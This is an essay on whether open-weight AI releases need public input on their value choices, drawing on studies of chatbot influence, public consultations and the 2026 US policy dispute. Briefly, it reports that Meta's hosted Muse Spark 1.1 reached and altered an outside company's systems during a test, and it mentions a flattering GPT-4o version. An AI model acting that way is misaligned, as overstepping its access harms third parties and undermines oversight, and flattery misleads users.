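Changes in language are easier to follow over years than changes in opinion, because people leave recordings of their speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied words that ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve". For a later version, they analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, keeping only unscripted conversation to exclude people reading model-written text aloud. For each word, they estimated how its use would have changed without ChatGPT by combining the trends of words that ChatGPT did not favour.

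Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than this estimate predicted. By April 2026, when the data end, it appeared in about 15 per cent fewer. The decline began as people started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models also used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates.

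The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Three minutes is much too short to establish a lasting effect on individuals, so the evidence of persistence comes from the podcasts.

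Word choice is also different from values, and someone can say "meticulous" more often without changing their mind about anything. The study matters to the objection mainly because it documents a lasting influence that nobody intended and most people missed. The example of "delve" weakens the objection, since speakers stopped using the word once they knew where it came from.

People's ideas may recover more slowly than their vocabulary. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment with 61 university students, some of whom did creative tasks with ChatGPT over seven days while the rest worked alone. When the first group lost access, their creativity returned to its earlier level, but their ideas stayed more alike. The study was small, but it included a follow-up a month later and is one of the few to examine which effects last after people lose access to a model.

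### The lock-in hypothesis

Models learn from people's writing, and people then learn from the models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could fix a population's beliefs in place. If so, the objection would not depend on how long a single conversation affects someone, because the loop would keep renewing the effect.

In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes their own observations and reports a belief to the system, which pools the reports and sends back a combined estimate. Users treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The system then learns from the inflated beliefs and passes them on again.

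Whether this matters depends on how much the users and the system trust each other. Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the system gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives to the system's. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by *n* × *a* × *b*. Old errors fade if this factor is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the group finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so the recycled beliefs swamp anything the users newly observe and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

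The calculation also leaves out that real users check facts and talk to one another. People may trust a pooled opinion less as the group behind it grows. The calculation concerns questions with a correct answer. On euthanasia, the worry is instead that people's varied views would converge on one.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by a small OpenAI model, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four disputed topics. In every case the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But copies of one model probably agree more readily than real people would.

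Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. It fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the switches to a new version of either model that they could test. A further analysis of the most active users found a decline on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. They also note that influence from a model need not be harmful or irreversible.

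If the hypothesis is right, it probably applies more to hosted models than to published ones. A downloaded file does not learn from its users, although its successors and derivatives may train on text that it helped to write. The provider of a hosted service can train the next version on its users' conversations. The ability to revise the model, which is supposed to make hosting safer, therefore also allows this feedback between users and the model.

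### Turning off X's algorithm

Social media provides the clearest case of a reversible setting whose effects outlasted it. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they follow and one that an algorithm selects and orders. Ranking a feed is moderation only in the broad sense of deciding what people see.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump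 unacceptable. Among users who started on the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, so that feed contained posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced. Even if X changed its ranking rule for everyone, people would still be following the same accounts.

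A company could go further and reset those lists, but users would reasonably object that they had chosen the accounts themselves. The experiment also compares two groups that differed from the start, since about three quarters of participants had been using the default algorithmic feed and the rest had been using the other one. Seven weeks may also be too short for opinions to drift back. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may move faster than deeper political identities.

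### Stopping a cause and undoing its effects

The evidence supports part of the objection, since hosted models and ranking rules do still affect people who have stopped using them. But Andrae defines a consequence as irreversible only if undoing it is impossible or prohibitively expensive, and most of these effects don't meet that definition. Opinions drifted back, and speakers dropped "delve". Teng and colleagues' chatbot made some judgments stricter and others more lenient, which suggests that a second conversation could reverse the effects of the first.

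The difference between hosted and published models largely remains, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model even when it cannot undo the model's effects. If the effects fade, withdrawing the model achieves most of the correction. If they never fade, withdrawal still limits how many people are affected. If a slanted model permanently changes the views of 1,000 new people a day, a provider that withdraws it after 30 days has affected 30,000 people. If the model is published and people use copies at the same rate for two years, the total is 730,000.

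The calculation assumes that the provider notices the slant and wants to remove it. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users complained, but people seldom notice the influences in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Outsiders cannot easily check either. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a paper on how adjustable AI behaviour could affect people's thinking, observes that researchers and users have little insight into how providers choose a model's settings, how often they change them or what the overall effects are.

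Anyone can test an open-weight model's file repeatedly, as researchers did with DeepSeek's R1, so outsiders are more likely to find a slant in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. But only a hosted model's provider can remove a slant for every user. A provider that let outsiders test its hosted model and acted on what they found would combine both advantages.

### The size of the audience

Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. No open-weight model is known to have a direct audience that large, although nobody can count the people who encounter one indirectly, such as through a clinic or a letting agent. A hosted model could therefore do more irreversible damage in total, even if its provider can correct it. If it permanently shifted 900 million people by 0.1 points each, the total would be 90 million points, compared with 20 million for an open-weight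 model that shifted 10 million people by 2 points each.

These numbers are invented, and adding up small shifts can mislead. A change of 0.1 points may make no difference to anybody, while a patient who gets slanted advice at a bad moment may suffer a great deal. Small shifts matter more when they all point the same way, as they could if hundreds of millions of people used one model. Yakura and colleagues compare many people talking to a few systems to early broadcasting.

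Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company that supplies a persuasive model could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions the model will argue for, even if everybody had equal access to it. Publishing the weights weakens that power, because other people can retrain the model to argue the other side. But it also means the supplier can no longer refuse service to a fraudster or a covert propaganda campaign. Whether publishing is better on balance depends on whether the supplier or its customers are more likely to abuse the model.

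### Does the objection lower the standard or raise it?

If hosted and published models have similar effects, that is a reason to hold them to the same standard. Objectors conclude that open weights need no special standard, but a society could treat the two alike either by relaxing the standard for published models or by raising it for hosted ones. The choice depends on whether providers already make these decisions legitimately. Someone who thinks Meta handled its 2025 rule change badly cannot use its procedure as the benchmark for everyone else.

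The case for requiring less legitimacy is that novelists, newspapers and schoolfriends also change people's values, sometimes for life, and nobody expects a novelist to consult the public first. The experiments above also overstate an ordinary chatbot's influence, because in most of them the researchers instructed the model to persuade or gave it a strong slant. Where a model's influence is weak and people can easily choose another, its developer should not need special approval, even if it publishes the weights. For example, a hobbyist whose model has 300 users has made an irreversible release, but hardly anyone has grounds to complain about it.

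Unlike a novelist, the provider of a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users can change what all of them hear on the same day without announcing it. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical provider that makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. This seemingly harmless change would quieten complaints about policing more than complaints about taxes if past training had treated anger about policing as abusive more often. Such a decision has a strong claim to outside scrutiny even though the provider can reverse it next month.

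The objection therefore defeats a standard based on irreversibility alone. The replacement would also consider how many people a model influences, how strongly, and whether they can avoid it. Under that standard, the largest hosted models face more demands than most open ones.

Irreversibility still affects when a developer has to meet the standard. A provider can watch its audience grow and accept more scrutiny as it does, as Collingridge's advice suggests. A developer that publishes weights has to decide before it knows whether 300 people or 300 clinics will use the model, and it cannot attach new conditions to the copies later. It should therefore prepare for the audience the model could plausibly reach. For an unknown hobbyist, that may be almost nobody, but Alibaba's Qwen models already had more than 150,000 derivatives by 2026, so the company can expect people to build on the next one.

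## What would stronger legitimacy before release involve, and who could require it?

A developer that publishes weights has to satisfy its critics before it knows who will use the model. It could publish its value choices, invite comments on a draft, consult a representative sample of the public, submit to independent review, host the model for a time before publishing the weights, or release several versions. Companies have tried most of these steps, though mainly for hosted models, and almost no laws require them.

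### Publishing value choices and inviting comments

The easiest step is for developers to write down their value choices and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Both companies can revise these documents along with their models. A statement about published weights would need more detail, because it would have to stay accurate for as long as people used the copies. It should list the contested subjects on which the model refuses or takes a side, the instructions that raters received, and what the developer left out of the training data. If DeepSeek had published such a list for R1, Rager and colleagues would not have needed a search program to find the topics the model refused.

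Sometimes the law makes the choice for the developer. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to omit something from laws that require it to assert something false. They think a developer can honestly obey a law requiring omission, such as Europe's "right to be forgotten", if it reads the law narrowly and has the model flag the omission. If a gag order forbids the flag, they think the developer should publish a general description of the legal constraints in each country. In their view, a developer cannot honestly obey a law that requires a false claim, but it can have the model decline to discuss the subject if the law permits silence.

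Disclosure mainly helps people who choose models. A charity could check the list before installing a chatbot on its helpline, but its callers would probably never see it, and neither the charity nor the callers would have had a say in its contents.

American government agencies give the public a limited say in their rules. They usually have to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule if they did not. NTIA asked for comments in early 2024 before it reported on open weights (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*), though that consultation concerned policy towards open models in general. A developer could do the same for one model by publishing a draft of its value statement, waiting 60 days, and releasing the final text with its answers to the comments. But no court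 could overrule a poor answer, and commenters select themselves, which is why Seger and colleagues rate open consultations low. Sixty days is also long in this market. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it began hosting the model.

Comments also have to come early enough to affect the model. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which the public could influence a model, starting with whether anyone should build it for a given use and continuing through data collection, annotators' labels, the model's architecture and training goals. The paper does not propose or test a particular procedure. Early input is especially valuable for open-weight models because other people can often retrain a refusal away but can hardly supply missing data. A developer that asks for comments only after pre-training is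 mostly asking about choices that its users could change anyway.

### Asking a representative public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, to help write a constitution for a language model. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public put more emphasis than Anthropic on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

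Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two models performed about equally well on language and maths tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. They also had similar political leanings, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias across nine categories. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

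The organisers' handling of disagreement matters more for legitimacy. Participants fell into two opinion groups, and a statement entered the constitution only if it had enough support in both. The organisers therefore dropped one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but critics of irreversible releases worry mostly about questions that divide people. The model still had to answer those questions, and the public's principles gave it little guidance.

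OpenAI published a similar exercise on its Model Spec in August 2025. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked alternative answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Spec called for. The two mostly agreed, and where they did not, OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec and adopted only some of them. The participants could therefore influence the models only through a text that OpenAI controlled.

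Bachmann and colleagues cite a scale of democratic involvement that runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Both exercises belong near the consultation end, because the companies designed the procedure and kept control of the final decision.

Developers of open-weight models have done less. In October 2023 Meta, which publishes its Llama models, worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to consult 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small groups, questioned experts, and answered a survey before and after. This process was closer than an ordinary survey to the assemblies that Seger and colleagues prefer. But the participants discussed principles for chatbots in general and had no say over whether Meta published any model.

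The closest example of public input on an open model's values before release is Apertus, which two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre published in September 2025. The developers wrote a charter on how the model should respond to contested subjects and surveyed a small number of Swiss residents on whether they agreed with it, but kept the decision to publish for themselves. People who accept a principle such as neutrality often disagree about what it requires, so agreement with a charter is weak evidence of agreement with a model's answers.

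Even a well-chosen sample reveals little about small groups. A survey of 1,000 people measures the whole population's opinion to within about 3 percentage points. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would supply about ten respondents, so the margin of error for that group's opinion would be about 31 points. A developer that wants to know whether its model misstates the group's history has to ask its members separately.

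### Which public counts?

A model used worldwide has no obvious electorate, and the result of a consultation can depend on how the developer defines one. Suppose 70 per cent of people in country A and 30 per cent in country B want a model to discuss assisted dying as an ordinary medical choice. Country A has 300 million people and 60 million of the model's users. Country B has 1.4 billion people and 40 million users. If the developer counts users equally, 54 per cent are in favour. If it counts inhabitants equally, only 37 per cent are.

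Counting users leaves out people such as the housing association's tenants, who are affected by a model that somebody else runs, while counting inhabitants gives most of the weight to people who may never encounter it. The provider of a hosted model could avoid the choice by giving different answers in the two countries, but the publisher of weights releases the same file everywhere and has to guess who its users will be. The publisher could at least state on the model's page whom it consulted, so that a clinic in Kenya would know the approval came from Americans.

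Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should also decide how much weight each group gets, for instance through a council advised by experts, so that developers cannot use technical arguments to override public input. But somebody has to choose the council, which Steingrüber and Baum describe as a bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure depends on assumptions that people may reasonably reject, such as that every vote should count equally, and it cannot justify its result unless someone can justify those assumptions.

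### Doubts about democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls do not meet a real demand for legitimation and that they duplicate existing ways of governing. Participation also takes resources, he argues, which leads to new injustices. He thinks wider participation would leave some moral problems unaddressed and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the public bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

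His argument works well for the benefits office that uses an open-weight model to assess claims. A parliament and the courts already oversee the office, and improving that oversight would help claimants more than a survey about the model would. It works less well for a model that a company in Hangzhou publishes and a clinic in Nairobi installs, because no public body has authority over both.

Schuster and Kilov argue instead that crowdsourced moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give people who disagree with a model's moral answers a good reason to accept them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods leave open who chooses the values. That reply does not help a company that presents its raters as a public, because thousands of people may have compared answers for pay without deciding anything.

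Steingrüber and Baum argue that anyone who defends public input as a way to prevent illegitimate coercion has to show that a model's values can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts could not prevent it in another way. The last point is hard to show because a regulator advised by experts could make sure that people always had several models with different values to choose from.

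Public input could also be justified on practical grounds if large groups judge well, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which they do. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. At 45 per cent, the majority is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum point out that these conditions rarely hold, and that the theorem assumes there is a right answer. It therefore gives little support to people who want a vote because nobody knows whether a right answer exists.

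They conclude that relying only on experts or only on the public may not be enough, at least for some uses. For a published model, experts could reasonably check facts, such as whether its medical information is accurate, while the public helps decide which subjects it should treat as contested.

### Independent review and a hosted trial

An independent reviewer could check whether a model behaves as its developer claims without deciding whether the model's values are right. If the developer promises in its value statement that the model will present assisted dying as contested in every language, a reviewer can ask the model the same 500 questions in ten languages. This would catch differences like the one CAISI found between Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese and English. Reviewers from several countries would be more credible than a single government agency with a stake in the outcome.

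MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that testing these models is worthwhile even though users can remove their safeguards. He points out that people can also strip safety features from closed models, and that the possibility of removing a safeguard is no reason to leave it out. He is writing about safety, but his argument is stronger for values. Criminals have a reason to remove a model's refusal to write malicious software, but a clinic that has never thought about its booking system's view of unmarried couples has no reason to change it, so the reviewed default is likely to remain.

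A developer could host the model and have outsiders review it before deciding whether to publish the weights. For the review to have any authority, the developer would have to say in advance how long it will last, which findings would delay publication and who will judge them. Otherwise, the developer could treat any result as permission to publish.

Meta had an opportunity to work in this order in 2026. MacCarthy reports that Meta made its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 available on 9 July and disclosed on 5 August that the model had reached and altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta then planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to test that version less rigorously when people will be able to download it.

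Governments can also control a staged release without involving the public. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, with the US government approving access customer by customer, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Officials could veto access, but the people those customers would use the model on had no role in the decision.

### Releasing several versions

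A developer could also avoid choosing one set of values for everybody. Many developers of open-weight models publish a base model, which has had only pre-training, alongside a version refined for conversation. The base model leaves more choices to the people who build on it, though it still reflects its training data. But it is harder to use, so many people will download the conversational version and accept its defaults. The base model may also lack safeguards that protect third parties.

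Publishing several refined versions would let people who don't want to retrain a model themselves easily switch to another one. But with five contested subjects and three possible treatments of each, a developer would need 243 versions to cover every combination. It would more likely publish three or four, and people would dispute its choice of combinations.

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan argue that every model should be competent within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that values should vary only above this minimum. Versions could then differ on how to balance privacy against convenience, but not on whether a massacre took place. The minimum would settle some current disputes, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the objection that it is itself culturally specific.

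Offering several versions also gives the most choice to whoever installs the model, so a letting agent could pick the one that ranks applicants as he likes. Many people would probably install whichever version the developer listed first. Offering versions therefore suits people who use their own copy, but it does not replace review of the default or rules for landlords and clinics.

### Keeping a published model's values up to date

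Public approval can also go out of date. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI in 1956 had succeeded and trained a system on the values of their time, and that people used it as widely as they use language models now. The system would hold back moral change. She proposes keeping the part that represents people's values separate from the model, so that someone can update it without retraining the model.

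Her method first builds a small set of scoring functions, each measuring an answer on one dimension of value, such as care or respect for authority. It then represents each person by a few weights for how much each dimension matters to them. When a user asks a question, the model writes several possible answers, a jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the jury, the developer asks new people to compare some answers and calculates their weights from those comparisons.

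Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values she specified by hand. From their comparisons, the method recovered weights that ranked pairs of answers in the same order as their true weights 86 to 91 per cent of the time. She then drew 200 juries of 30 for each type of jury. When a jury mixed all three centuries, the voting rule often decided the outcome. On questions about gender equality and about marriage, two rules based on first choices most often elected the sixteenth-century jury's favourite answer, while two rules that used the whole ranking most often elected the twentieth-century jury's favourite. A designer could therefore settle a moral dispute by choosing the voting rule, while appearing to leave the decision to the jury.

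A developer could publish the jury as a separate file beside the model's weights, though Freedman does not discuss published weights. The developer could issue an updated jury every year, and a clinic could install it without retraining the model. This would be much easier than replacing the model, but nobody would have to install the update. Running the model would also take more computing power, because writing nine candidate answers takes about nine times as much as writing one. And the jury can choose only among the answers the model writes, so if every candidate repeats one government's account of an event, the jury cannot correct it.

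Her mathematics also gives a limit on how far a neglected jury could fall behind current values. Suppose society's values move by at most δ in each period, measured as a distance that cannot exceed 2. If the jury contains people recruited over the last ω periods, it lags by at most (ω − 1) × δ / 2, apart from errors in sampling and in estimating people's weights. If nobody then updates it for T periods, the limit rises to (ω − 1) × δ / 2 + T × δ. With δ at 0.02 and a jury drawn from five periods, the lag is at most 0.04. After ten periods without an update, it could reach 0.24, six times as much. Old copies would therefore still fall behind public values if nobody updated them, but their holders would have a simple way to catch up.

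### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Governments could make some of these steps compulsory, and in 2026 American politicians and companies argued about what to require of open-weight developers. In July, reports that US officials were considering restrictions on the use of Chinese open-weight models prompted the industry letter in defence of open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies and groups signed it at first, and more than 230 had signed by the time Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, wrote about it in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es).

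The signatories compared open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that open models spread the gains from AI and stop customers from depending on one provider, according to Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports. NTV's *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026), a Turkish report, says they conceded the main factual point in the argument about irreversibility, that published weights leave the developer's control and modified versions become hard to track. But they thought prohibition was the wrong response.

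Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded three days after the letter appeared. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that open models pose a somewhat higher risk because nobody can recall them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*. But he thought banning American businesses from using them would hardly stop criminals. He proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* adds that he agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition,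 at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He rejected their claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that a defence against an engineered virus could take years.

The Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He opposes a general ban on open models, but wants the review to include them and the government to outlaw any that fail. He expects copies of an outlawed model to survive, as illegal goods do on the dark web, but thinks American law could reach the hosting sites and cloud companies that ordinary users depend on. Because that law could not reach companies abroad, he recommends cooperation with China.

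Members of Congress alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, AsiaOne reports. The provider of a hosted model could build one, but a developer that publishes weights could not shut down copies that other people control, so a strict requirement would effectively ban publishing weights. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* reports concern that a Senate proposal could let the government shut down open-weight models that it considers a risk to public safety or the economy.

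Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just move access to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes tiered requirements that developers must meet before publishing, depending on the risk. The Manhattan Institute suggests giving leading laboratories the exemption from competition law that they want so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations.

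These proposals would do little about contested values. Amodei's tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. A model that treats euthanasia as plainly wrong would pass them. It would also pass Buytaert's test, which counts only mass casualties and comparable harm to whole systems as "catastrophic". Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, a developer would already have promised to publish on schedule, even if a consultation went badly.

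Buytaert's more general principle, that responsibility should follow control, is still useful for values. He would give different duties to the developer, the site that distributes the model, the company that builds a product with it, and the user. A letting agent would then be responsible for how his product ranks applicants, and the developer for what it left out of the training data, since it alone controlled that. A site such as Hugging Face controls the information on a model's page, so it could ask the developer of every widely used model to include a value statement there. This wouldn't require a new law, though a developer that objected could publish elsewhere.

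Governments have regulated models' values directly, but a legal requirement about values is not legitimate merely because a state imposes it. China's rules for public AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values", which is a likely source of R1's set answers about Taiwan. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The American order has much less force because it applies only to federal purchases, while the Chinese rules apply to a whole market. But in both cases a government decided what was acceptable without first finding out whether the people affected agreed.

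### Free speech and licences to publish

In the United States, a further obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The closest precedent is a court case about publishing encryption code. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his encryption program. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. According to SAN, an appeals court panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The rehearing never finished because the government had relaxed its rules, so the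 case left no final appellate ruling.

Legal scholars disagree about whether weights resemble Bernstein's program. Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines, so there is no general right to distribute them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would target what they do rather than what they express. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a strong claim to count as pure speech. If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and make it as narrow as possible.

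Governments can defend restrictions on malicious software by arguing that the restrictions target what the weights do. That defence doesn't work for restrictions on values, because someone who wants to restrict a model for how it discusses abortion objects to what it expresses. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) says the documents that encode a model's values offer the most leverage over its behaviour, but warns that regulating their contents runs into the First Amendment. A law that prescribed a model's opinions would probably fail in American courts, which would be good for people who disagree with the government of the day.

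A law that prescribed only a procedure would be easier to defend in court, but it could still be blocked. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it probably compelled them to speak on contested subjects. A compulsory value statement for models could face the same objection. The government could more safely offer incentives for a statement, such as research funding or the Manhattan Institute's exemption, or require one from companies that want government contracts.

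The European Union has more room to act. Its AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's power to recall models gives it some leverage. The Act does not require anyone to consult the public about a model's values.

American officials have restricted hosted models too. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, describes the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models as a licensing system and criticizes the government for not disclosing the threat or its legal authority. Licensing for open weights could be just as secretive. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.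 These protections usually mean clear criteria, a prompt decision, court review, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. They would also make licensing more legitimate in the sense used here, because a developer refused a licence would have a fair way to contest the decision.

The dispute was still unresolved on 4 November, when Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

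### Would a higher bar entrench the largest developers?

Critics of regulation suspect that companies with closed models want rules that would remove their open competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the July letter's first list of signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), though Google and OpenAI endorsed it later. Amodei wrote that a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, and that this was never Anthropic's aim. The letter's supporters have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

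The objection does not depend on anyone's motives, because compliance costs weigh more on small developers. Suppose a consultation, an outside review and a value statement together cost $500,000. That is 0.001 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10 per cent of the budget for a university group with $5 million. The group might keep its model private or never build it. People who wanted a model with different values would then have fewer options, and the values chosen by the remaining developers would be harder to avoid. Buytaert worries that rules only the largest laboratories can meet would have this effect without making anyone safer.

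The harm would be greatest under a rule that applied only to published weights. A hosted service with hundreds of millions of users would not have to consult the public, but the university would. A standard based on a model's influence would avoid this, and it could require small developers only to publish a value statement, which costs little. A public body could also run a standing panel and share its findings, so ten developers would not each have to survey 1,000 people about the same questions.

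These changes would answer most of the objection about cost. Another difficulty is that open models are easier for outsiders to examine. Farahany, a legal scholar, relays a point by Daniel Ho of Stanford University that people who worry most about bias should favour openness, because researchers can then audit the weights, while people who worry most about catastrophe should favour closure. People concerned about contested values are much closer to the first group. Requirements strict enough to stop developers from publishing weights would leave the public with models whose values are easier to revise but harder to inspect.
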